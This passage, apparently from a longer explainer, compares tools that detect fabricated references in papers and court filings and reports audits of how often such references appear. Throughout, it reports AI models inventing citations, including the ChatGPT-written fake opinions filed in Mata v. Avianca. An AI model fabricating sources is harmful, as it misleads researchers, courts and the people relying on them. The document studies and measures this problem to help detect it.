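| CheckIfExist | Crossref, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | Title, authors, journal and year | Mismatch or suspicious |
| HalluCiteChecker | Stored copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Title only, at 90 percent similarity | Adds the reference to a list of suspects |
| Hallucinator | 13 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, DBLP and PubMed | Title, authors and identifiers | Not found, after an optional web search |
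| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP and OpenAlex | Title, authors, year and agreement between databases | A hallucination score |
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology | Title, authors, year, venue and identifiers | A language model searches the web |
| AtomGPT checker | Semantic Scholar | Title, authors and journal | Likely hallucinated |
| CiteCheck | arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then the web | A language model compares the records | Major hallucination |
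| CiteAudit | Its own stored results, Google Search, then Google Scholar and publishers' pages | Title, authors, venue and identifier | Fake |

HalluCiteChecker (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) is the simplest. It is meant for peer reviewers, who may not be allowed to upload a confidential manuscript to an outside service or use a chatbot on it, so it runs on a laptop without an internet connection or a generative model. It compares only titles because authors' names are often shortened to initials or omitted under "et al.", and many references have no DOI. This should catch the false Self-Refine title, but it would miss a real title with invented authors.

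The stored collections also cover mainly computing and fields that use arXiv. A sample reference list in the paper includes Anscombe's *Intention*, a philosophy book that probably isn't in any of them. The book could still pass by accident if a collection contains a paper called "Intentions", because the two titles differ by one character out of ten, and that similarity of exactly 90 percent is enough to pass.

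Gianluca Stringhini, a computer security researcher at Boston University, built Hallucinator after seeing invented citations in submissions to a conference he was helping to run in 2025. *Fictional Bibliographies* (Kleber, 2026) reports that the tool uses no machine learning, allows for small typing errors, and leaves a person to judge anything it flags. SourcePulse's *hallucinator*, a summary of the software, adds that it queries its databases in parallel and can use stored copies to avoid request limits. Hallucinator deliberately skips some references, including those with short titles, which avoids the "Intentions" problem but leaves those references unchecked. Its optional web search confirms only that a title exists, so someone still has to check the authors.

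CheckIfExist gives authors more weight. If a title is more than 80 percent similar but fewer than 90 percent of the authors match, it subtracts half the percentage of unmatched authors from the title score. A reference with a perfect title scores 50 if no authors are correct and 62.5 if one in four is, before any further penalties. The tool reports that a reference exists if its best match scores above 50, a far more lenient threshold than İlter's for verification. It also lists the problems it found, which is the most useful part of the result, and a user who reads only the yes or no will miss it.

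### Adding a language model

RefChecker starts with fixed rules and uses a language model only for doubtful cases. It marks a reference for further checking if no database has it, if an identifier or web address leads elsewhere, or if the reference has at least three authors and fewer than 60 percent of them match. The language model then searches the web and rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), which used the tool on conference papers, counted only nonexistent works and seriously wrong author lists, not wrong years or venues. One large scan cost about four cents per paper.

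A web search can find reports and theses that the indexes lack, but the checker's final result may still be wrong. A sample result in RefChecker's documentation flags "Llama guard (M. A. Research, 2024)" as a likely fabrication because the tool found no matching paper. The reference is badly damaged, but Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and "M. A. Research" looks like "Meta AI Research" after some software processed it as a person's name.

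*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that separates retrieval from judgment. The program first searches for the closest real paper, and a language model then compares that paper with the citation and scores the agreement from 0 to 10, so the model doesn't have to remember whether the paper exists. A score of at least 7.25 means an exact match, a score from 1.25 up to 7.25 means a real paper cited with errors, and anything lower means a "major" hallucination. The researchers chose these cutoffs using 190 citations kept out of the test set. CiteCheck comes from FirstPrinciples, whose report-writing system Sadeghi and Khajavi tested.

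CiteCheck also uses a second language model to review cases where an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title. The false Self-Refine entry might not trigger this review, because its title is so close to the real one. The main comparison also checks authors, but it would probably class the entry as a real paper with errors, since only a score below 1.25 counts as a major hallucination. Readers would still see from that label that the entry has a problem, but anyone counting invented references by CiteCheck's "major" label would miss an entry that İlter counted as fabricated.

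*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter. It scores each field 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a single inconsistent field makes the result 0 and the reference "fake". The rules allow for abbreviated names and for the change of year when a preprint becomes a journal article, but not for a wrong identifier. The 41 real works with faulty identifiers in İlter's audit would therefore probably count as fake.

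The system has a shortcut that could cause the opposite error. It stores references it has verified, and accepts a new one without a search if its similarity in meaning to a stored reference scores above 0.92. Once the real Self-Refine paper is in the store, the altered version might score high enough to be accepted.

People can follow the same steps by hand or with an ordinary chatbot. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) recommends this to examiners of computing dissertations and provides prompts for checking first existence and then the other details. The existence prompt allows only "EXISTS" or "NOT FOUND" as an answer. In the paper's small trial, the one invented paper that Google's Gemini missed had a title very close to a real one. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots told to search didn't reliably do so, and that users couldn't tell where the evidence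 came from. A "NOT FOUND" could therefore mean that the chatbot didn't search.

### When a lookup fails

The specialized tools also differ in how well they distinguish a failed lookup from a failed match. The AtomGPT checker relies on a single index that limits the number of requests. If the index rejects a request or returns nothing, the tool has no candidates and gives the reference a score of zero, which falls in the "likely hallucinated" range. The tool can therefore give a real paper that label when the service is busy.

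Using more databases makes this less likely, but only if the program combines their results carefully. When a match is uncertain, CheckIfExist compares the author lists from three databases. Its published pseudocode counts an author as confirmed only if all three list them, and flags the rest as possible fabrications. If one database returned nothing, this rule would flag every real author.

CiteCheck records each source's result so someone can later see what happened, and it moves on to the next source if a request fails. But its three labels don't include "not checked". If every source were down, CiteCheck would have no candidate paper, just as it would for an invented reference.

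Retrying resolves many temporary failures. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, gives each request 10 to 15 seconds and retries a failed one up to three times, waiting longer each time. Retrying doesn't help with manuscripts that no index has ever listed. *RefVerifier* (2026) labels these "unvalidatable" and reserves "suspicious" for references with signs of invention, such as a title and authors that contradict each other. A reviewer can then ask the author for a copy of an unpublished manuscript without treating the reference as a probable fake.

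## How accurate are the checkers, and how many published references are fabricated?

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr reported a test of five of these tools on the same 104 references. They had checked each reference by hand and found something wrong with 33. *Recall* is the share of the bad references that a tool flags, *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of the good references that it flags.

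| Tool | Bad references flagged / missed | Good references flagged / accepted | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 / 1 | 36 / 35 | 97% | 47% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 / 2 | 34 / 37 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 / 4 | 28 / 43 | 88% | 51% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 / 9 | 53 / 18 | 73% | 31% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 / 15 | 20 / 51 | 55% | 47% | 28% |

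Hallucinator had the best precision, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the good references than of the bad ones. Its precision was 31 percent, while flagging all 104 references would have given 32 percent. HalRef is designed for papers in the two-column format of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), so other layouts may have caused errors.

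These figures are rough. The references came from only three documents, which Badalova and Mayr chose because they contained bad citations, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 bad references. Even if the references were a random sample, Hallucinator's true recall could be from about 73 to 95 percent. References also counted as problematic if they had a wrong DOI, venue or publication status, so some of the 33 may be real papers with metadata errors. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so it can't detect a wrong DOI, which may explain much of its low recall.

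*HALLMARK* offers a larger test, with 2,526 references. Most of the bad ones are real references that were altered or fake ones that a language model invented, but 108 come from published papers. Twelve language models judged more than a thousand of the references from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each caught a little over 91 percent of the bad references, but Claude also flagged 16 percent of the good ones, and DeepSeek flagged 70 percent. A program that only looked up DOIs flagged 4 percent of the good references but caught only 22 percent of the bad ones.

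The models raised more false alarms when they could search. With up to five lookups per reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall rose to 99 percent, but its false alarm rate reached 43 percent, more than three times its rate from memory in the same round of tests. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though every database lacks many real papers.

*HALLMARK* reports much better results from running a rule-based program first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. This combination caught 99 percent of the bad references and flagged under 4 percent of the good ones. The program was built alongside the benchmark, so the paper treats these figures as an upper limit.

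Accuracy also depends on how old the cited papers are and how the prompt is worded. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was 41 percent on the main test, where nearly all the real papers dated from 2021 to 2023, and 76 percent on a set with real papers from 2024 and 2025. Rewording the prompt alone changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. All of these models were available by May 2026. Newer ones will recognize more recent papers, but any model working from memory will have trouble with papers published after its training data ends.

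### Why most flags are wrong

About a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were bad. The share in published papers is far lower, so each flag, like each failed search, is much less likely to point to a fabrication. With *f* again standing for the share of references that are fabricated, Bayes' rule gives the precision of a checker with recall *r* and false alarm rate *a* as

*rf* / (*rf* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

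Among 10,000 references from survey papers like the ones İlter audited, about 14 would be fabricated. If Hallucinator performed as it did in the test, it would flag 12 of those, along with 39 percent of the 9,986 genuine references, or about 3,940. An editor would have to check some 3,950 flagged references to find the 12 fabrications.

The table repeats the calculation for the two-stage system in *HALLMARK* and for a hypothetical checker with the same recall but a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

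| Checker | Correct flags if 14 in 10,000 are fabricated | Correct flags if 200 in 10,000 are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 12 of 3,950 | 176 of 4,041 |
| Two-stage system | 14 of 383 | 198 of 561 |
| Imaginary checker | 14 of 24 | 198 of 208 |

Half of a checker's flags will be right only if its false alarm rate is about as low as the share of references that are fabricated. A flag multiplies the odds that a reference is fabricated by the recall divided by the false alarm rate. For Hallucinator in this test, that ratio is about 2.2, so a flag raises the odds from roughly 1:700 to 1:320.

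The right-hand column assumes that 2 percent of references are fabricated, which *HALLMARK*'s developers consider realistic for a conference. At that rate, only about 16 percent of the references flagged by the best independent checker they tested would be fabricated, and the checker would miss more than half of the fabrications. Two percent looks high for published papers but may be about right for weak submissions. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, by August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators were fabricated. A checker would therefore be more useful for screening submissions than for searching the published literature.

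İlter's audit had a far lower false alarm rate, but most of its flags were still wrong. On its first pass, the program flagged 49 of the 9,012 references because no record matched or the identifier led to a different work. Only 5 of the 49 were fabricated. The other 44 were false alarms, which made up about half a percent of all references but nine-tenths of the flags. The first pass also missed 8 of the 13 fabrications, rating them as partial matches.

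İlter found those eight by reviewing all 326 doubtful references, or 25 for every fabrication. The final count could still be slightly off because nobody else checked the verdicts, and for 280 of the references İlter relied on the record the program had found and on knowledge of the literature, without searching for each one.

Other teams have found about as few fabrications among the references they suspected. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched papers on computing education, flagged 464 references as suspicious, and confirmed that 30 were fabricated. They also classified 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the publisher's data had garbled a reference that was correct in the printed paper.

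The organizers of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had similar trouble with their own checker, which had a "significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). It would flag, for example, a foreign-language paper cited by an English translation of its title. At least three people reviewed each submission with flagged references before the organizers rejected any.

Several flags in one bibliography are much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single flag, because software errors usually affect isolated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious citation and confirmed that 295 of them contained a fabricated one. Fabrication was confirmed in 5 percent of papers with a single suspicious citation and 77 percent of those with four or more. But an editor who ignored papers with a single flag would have missed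 123 of the 295.

### How 17 percent became 0.14 percent

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported a far higher figure for the same 50 survey papers ten months before İlter published the count of 13 in 9,012. This earlier version classed 939 of 5,514 citations, or 17.0 percent, as "phantoms" that led to no real work. İlter called this rate an equilibrium, calculated that half of all good citations would be lost within about four generations of surveys, and argued that the true rate was probably higher, perhaps 27 percent. After a question about the paper from a reader, Rafał Wrona, İlter re-examined the data and withdrew these claims.

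None of the 939 flagged citations turned out to be fabricated. The new program automatically verified 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the old program had mistaken for citations. İlter reviewed 37 by hand and found no fabrications. The remaining 42 included web pages, real works with faulty identifiers and references the program couldn't check.

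One cause was the faulty DOI extraction described earlier. Of the 154 supposedly broken DOIs, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. The remaining five looked like complete arXiv DOIs.

The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers had 3,079 references, about a third of the total, and three of them contained nine of the 13 fabrications. The old audit therefore missed most of the fabricated references, in addition to flagging hundreds of real works.

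The January paper contained warning signs. It attributed 78.5 percent of the phantoms to text extraction errors and described only 48 as pure hallucinations, but it still used the total of 939 for its headline. None of the 48 was actually fabricated. The paper also gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 18 percent, which accounts for chance in which citations were sampled, but not for a program that misreads them.

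The same method gives a range of about 0.08 to 0.25 percent for the new rate. That range is probably too narrow, because all 13 fabrications came from four papers, and one more bad bibliography could have changed the result a lot. The 13 also include a few that İlter judged only likely to be fabricated. Even so, the rate for these surveys can't be anywhere near 17 percent.

### Two audits of the biomedical literature

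Two much larger audits covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, and their results also differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 146,932 fabricated references would appear during 2025 in PubMed Central, arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints) and SSRN (working papers in social science and law). They counted only the rise in unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT. Their data ended in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year.

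By that August, an estimated 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv were fabricated, compared with 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Because PubMed Central is so large, it accounted for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 fabricated references estimated for the month. The headline figure therefore depends mostly on PubMed Central, where another team counted far fewer fabricated references.

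In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined nearly 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in January and early February 2026.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a single month is twice the number of fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The table converts both results to the same units, using the average number of references per paper in each audit.

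| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from PubMed Central | 374,807, a 10 percent random sample | 2,471,758 |
| References checked | 19.2 million | 97.1 million |
| What counts as fabricated | The rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level | A reference whose title is in none of four databases |
| Period compared | August 2025 | October to December 2025 |
| Share of checked references | 0.27% | About 0.013% |
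| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | About 1,390 | 51 |

Even in the same units, the per-paper estimates differ by a factor of about 27. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues evidently scaled their monthly figure up from their sample to the whole archive.

The most likely explanation is that the teams checked different kinds of references. Topaz and colleagues included only references with a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. This left out 23 percent of the references, mostly to websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't cover. But publishers' software often adds the numbers by searching PubMed for each reference, and a search for an invented paper should find nothing. Many invented papers would therefore have been left out too. The audit could catch an invented paper only if its reference had another work's number,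 perhaps because a chatbot had made up the number or software had matched the reference to the wrong paper.

Relatively few such references would close the gap. If all the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated were among those without PubMed numbers, they would make up only about 1.2 percent of that group.

Topaz and colleagues also filtered suspected fabrications strictly. They compared each citation with the record under its PubMed number, used a language model to remove mismatches that looked like formatting differences or shortened titles, and searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Three reviewers checked 500 results and found a precision of 91 percent, which is excellent for something so rare. But this kind of filtering can also remove real fabrications, especially those with titles close to real ones. According to Practical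 Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the reviewers' check couldn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the system missed.

Zhao and colleagues could also have overestimated fabrication. Their method assumes that without language models, the share of unmatched titles would have stayed at its earlier level. If authors began citing more works that were too new or obscure to appear in the indexes, the method would count the increase as fabrication. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the assumed share would be enough to produce the whole PubMed Central estimate.

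Other versions of the analysis gave similar results. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing on arXiv also had higher rates of fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44. That makes it hard to blame the rise entirely on gaps in indexing, though fields that adopt AI quickly may also cite more unindexed material.

Both teams looked for titles that don't exist, so neither would count a reference with a real title and invented authors. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references, 17 of which had real titles. They paid special attention to mismatched authors, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere, but it suggests that title searches miss a substantial number of fabricated references.

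The Topaz count is best read as a minimum. The Zhao estimate could be close to the truth, but it needs a direct check, such as searching by hand for each of a thousand recent references without PubMed numbers. If the Zhao estimate is right and the fabrications missing from the Topaz count are in this group, about a dozen of the thousand should be invented.

The teams agree much better about the trend. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and fabricated references per paper in the Topaz audit grew more than twelvefold between 2023 and the end of 2025. Neither audit shows what produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues note that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, could account for some of the fabricated ones.

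Both audits also found that the fabricated references are spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. In the Topaz audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two. Some papers have many more. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 60 percent of the 30 references checked were invented. The rate of fabrication was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors often rely on reviews for a summary of the evidence.

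### Counts from conferences

Conference counts usually give the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. This can be much larger than the share of references that are fabricated, because a typical paper has dozens of references and one fabricated reference is enough for the paper to be counted.

Sakai and colleagues studied three major conferences on language processing and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or about 0.3 and 2.6 percent of papers. The share reached 3.7 percent at the last of the 2025 conferences. These are minimum figures, because the team checked only citations that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. ACL (2026) announced that final checks had found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

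Denny and colleagues found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where they affected 2.3 percent of papers. They searched papers from 2021 onward but could confirm fabrications only in the 2025 and 2026 papers. This supports the view that the problem is new, since the same method would presumably have caught some older cases if they had been common.

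Counts for the same conference can still differ widely. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzes 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, found by scanning the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those accepted. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that roughly one in twenty papers at the same conference has at least two references that are probably fabricated. That rate is nearly five times as high, even though it leaves out papers with only one such reference.

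Some of the difference may come from definitions, because Russinovich and colleagues count real titles with seriously wrong author lists as fabricated. False alarms may also contribute. Their tool, RefChecker, flagged half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test, although that test counted more kinds of error than the conference audit did. Russinovich and colleagues report that usually less than 1 percent of references are fabricated, and at such low rates even a few false alarms per thousand references could noticeably inflate the count.

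## Can court cases be checked in the same way?

American court decisions have more convenient identifiers than most papers, because lawyers cite them by their place in a printed series, called a *reporter*. Liu and colleagues give the example "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series ("F.2d"). Page 767 is the pincite, the page with the relevant passage. The parentheses give the court, which is the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and the year.

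A program can look up a case by its volume, reporter and first page, without judging whether two titles are similar enough to match. The same decision can have several of these citations because different publishers print it. *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, for example, is at both 558 U.S. 100 and 130 S. Ct. 599. Most of the trouble with checking cases comes from decisions that no reporter prints, which have no volume or page number.

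### How the CourtListener lookup works

The lookup service first finds the citations in a block of text using Eyecite, a program that Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. The developers analyzed more than 50 million citations from over two centuries and believe they have identified every reporter abbreviation in American case law. Eyecite also converts citations to a standard form, changing "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644", for example.

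The service then looks for a match among its 18 million citations. It had nearly ten million when Lissner announced its launch in 2024 in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*. The service returns a status code for each citation it checks.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a decision | "576 US 644" leads to *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | The citation matches more than one decision | "1 H. 150" leads to *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* and *Fell v. Parke* |
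| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but the reporter isn't on the list | "33 Umbrella 422" |
| 404 | The reporter is real, but no decision in the database has this citation | "1 U.S. 200" |

The "H." in the second example could stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. Two of the three have a decision at volume 1, page 150, so the service returns both, and the user has to work out which the writer meant. The court's name in the brackets would usually identify the right one.

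A 400 error is better evidence than a 404 that a citation was invented, because the list of reporters is probably close to complete, while the list of decisions isn't. But a misprint or a foreign reporter could also produce a 400.

The service returns a fifth code, 429, for citations it hasn't looked up. A single request can contain up to 64,000 characters, or about 50 pages, but the service looks up only the first 250 citations. It also has a limit of 60 valid citations per minute. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking it would take at least five requests. A program that treated every code except 200 as a sign that a citation was invented would wrongly flag every citation after the 250th in a request.

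The service doesn't look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to the previous source, so these references get no code. If a brief cites an invented statute and nothing else, the service returns an empty list, which a careless user could mistake for a clean result.

### What a 404 proves

Real citations can fail a database check. Liu and colleagues collected federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021 that contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10 percent. The briefs were written before ChatGPT came out, so nearly all of the unmatched citations must have been real cases or human errors.

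Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Courts choose not to print many of their opinions in a reporter, and lawyers call these opinions unpublished even when anyone can read them. Westlaw and Lexis put many of them online under their own numbers, such as "2006 WL 644442" for *Walters v. Benedict College*, a decision of a federal court in South Carolina. CourtListener may have the text of such an opinion but not its Westlaw number, so a search for the number returns a 404 even if the text is there.

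This makes a 404 fairly weak evidence that a citation is bad. Suppose that 66 of the 1,000 citations in a chatbot's draft are bad, about the rate Liu and colleagues measured for one ChatGPT model. If CourtListener lacks 10 percent of the 934 good ones, about 93 of their lookups will fail. Even if every bad citation also failed, about six in ten of the failures would be real cases.

Writers also get numbers wrong. In one of the old briefs, a lawyer typed "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659. This kind of error can lead to a 404 or to an unrelated case, depending on whether another decision starts on that page. A correct page number can also fail if it comes from the middle of a decision. A search for "130 S. Ct. 608" returned a 404 because *Mohawk* starts nine pages earlier. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* sensibly distinguishes small errors like these from a case that a reader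 can find no information about anywhere, which an AI may have invented.

LawDroid, a legal technology company, built a checker called CiteCheck AI on the CourtListener database. (FirstPrinciples' CiteCheck, which checks papers, is a different program.) Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, tested CiteCheck AI for LawNext by adding a few fake citations to a brief he had once filed. The tool flagged all the fakes, but it also showed the same message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number.

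The tool rejected other real cases because of abbreviations. Ambrogi had cited *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, but the database spells out "United States Department of Justice". It scored the two names as 71.7 percent similar, below its threshold of 80 percent. A checker could avoid this by expanding standard abbreviations before comparing names.

Ambrogi didn't mind the false alarms, since he would rather recheck a few real cases than miss a fake. That makes sense for a lawyer checking a brief full of familiar cases. A court clerk checking a brief by someone else would have to look into every flagged case, and someone without a Westlaw subscription might have no way to confirm that a flagged case is real.

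### Looking beyond the number

A better checker would search for the parties' names and the court's own case number when it can't find the citation. Liu and colleagues tested how language models handled 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, flagged about 11 percent, because it often searched for the opinion itself when it couldn't find the number.

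GPT-5 handled *Walters v. Benedict College* in a similar way. After the 404, it searched the web and found the case cited, with the same Westlaw number, in a document from a federal lawsuit filed in 2014. That is good evidence that the case exists, because the lawsuit is much older than ChatGPT. A citation in a recent document would be weaker evidence, since its author might have copied a made-up citation.

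A search for the opinion can confirm that a case exists without checking its citation number, which may be wrong. In a 2025 lawsuit against Colgate-Palmolive, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975. On Westlaw, that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case. Someone limited to free databases would probably get a 404 error and never learn about the mismatch.

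### Filling the gaps

Liu and colleagues want courts to give the public free access to all case reporters and to official versions of their opinions. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. They also suggest building checkers on top of the commercial databases, which would help subscribers but do little for people who can't afford a subscription.

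Free Law Project will soon fill some of the gaps by adding case records and filings from courts in five states to CourtListener, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). But even the commercial databases are incomplete. Opinions from state trial courts, which handle the vast majority of American cases, rarely reach Westlaw, according to *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

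Canada has a more complete free registry. CanLII, a nonprofit that the country's law societies maintain, covers all Canadian courts and has nearly every case decided since 2001. Canadian citations also depend less on publishers. In "2025 HRTO 2715", for example, "HRTO" stands for the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, which assigned the number 2715. In that decision, the tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't expect people who represent themselves to check cases this easily.

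However, Liu and colleagues found that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so an open-source program can't use it to check a whole brief. A Canadian can still check a single case by hand with more confidence than an American can. Programs can search CourtListener freely, but it lacks many cases.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury lawsuit against an airline in a federal court in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and later explained that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers at first stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT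 had also written.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by the next morning Westlaw and Lexis had both added the opinion's text, though it stayed there only briefly.

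A simple lookup would have prevented all this. When Ambrogi gave the *Mata* brief to CiteCheck AI, it flagged every invented case in about 50 seconds. That tool didn't exist in 2023, but CourtListener already had a free page where anyone could look up one citation at a time.

*Mata* was the first prominent case of its kind, but not the first. On 8 May 2023 an appeals court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities. The judges suspected that he had used a program like ChatGPT.

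### Counting the cases

Both cases are in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

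Charlotin labels the errors in each case by type, mainly as "fabricated", "false quotes" or "misrepresented". Another label covers outdated law, such as an overturned case cited as current. The *Mata* entry lists ten fabricated items, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, and an existence check can find only the ten fabricated items.

People who represent themselves account for most of the American cases. The database had 160 American cases involving them and 114 involving lawyers when Pfefferkorn analyzed it in October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* A year later, Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 885 and 587. Both numbers had grown more than fivefold, but the share involving people who represent themselves had risen only from 58% to 60%.

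Pfefferkorn also found that 90 percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so this doesn't show that they are more careless. They may also have less money for research subscriptions, as the *Mata* lawyers' explanation suggests.

The database undercounts the problem, since a case appears in it only if someone noticed the error and a court wrote about it. UNC Law Library reports that about 720 of the American entries in June 2026 came from federal courts and 340 from state courts, even though state courts hear far more cases. An entry also doesn't necessarily mean that a court punished anyone. By Vaquill AI's count, the database records a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 cases involving American lawyers.

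The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert's article appeared. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures could still rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than its count for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

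Charlotin's quarterly counts are better evidence of the recent trend in affected filings. Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the number was growing steadily, but their graph shows a running total, which keeps growing even when fewer cases arrive each month.

### How often do models invent cases?

The database can't show which models invent the most cases, because courts usually don't find out which model a party used. Only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but ChatGPT could lead the list because more people use it.

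Liu and colleagues collected filings in which courts had found invented citations, and worked backward to write 92 prompts that could have produced similar documents. One prompt was a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay her court fees. It included details of her income and instructions to cite relevant cases. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

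The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The models averaged about 11 citations per document, so the table also shows how often a document with that many citations would have at least one hallucinated citation if the errors were spread evenly at random.

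| Model | Hallucinated citations | Documents with at least one, if they have 11 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | About 25% | 96% |
| Best GPT-4o release, 2024 | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, 2025 | 6.57% | 53% |

Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the figures in the last column lower. But newer models write more citations per document than older ones, so a typical GPT-5.1 draft would have more than 11 citations that could be wrong.

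The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Newer models may cite more obscure cases, which could explain part of the increase but not all of it. Half of the real cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other documents, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. But the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all, and one of them had the lowest error rate.

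These results apply to free versions of ChatGPT up to late 2025, and paid or newer models may do better. That would fit Charlotin's explanation for the falling number of court cases, though lawyers may also have become more careful. Hicks describes more recent research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models made mistakes with real cases, such as relying on decisions that a court had set aside.

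## How are packages and functions checked in code?

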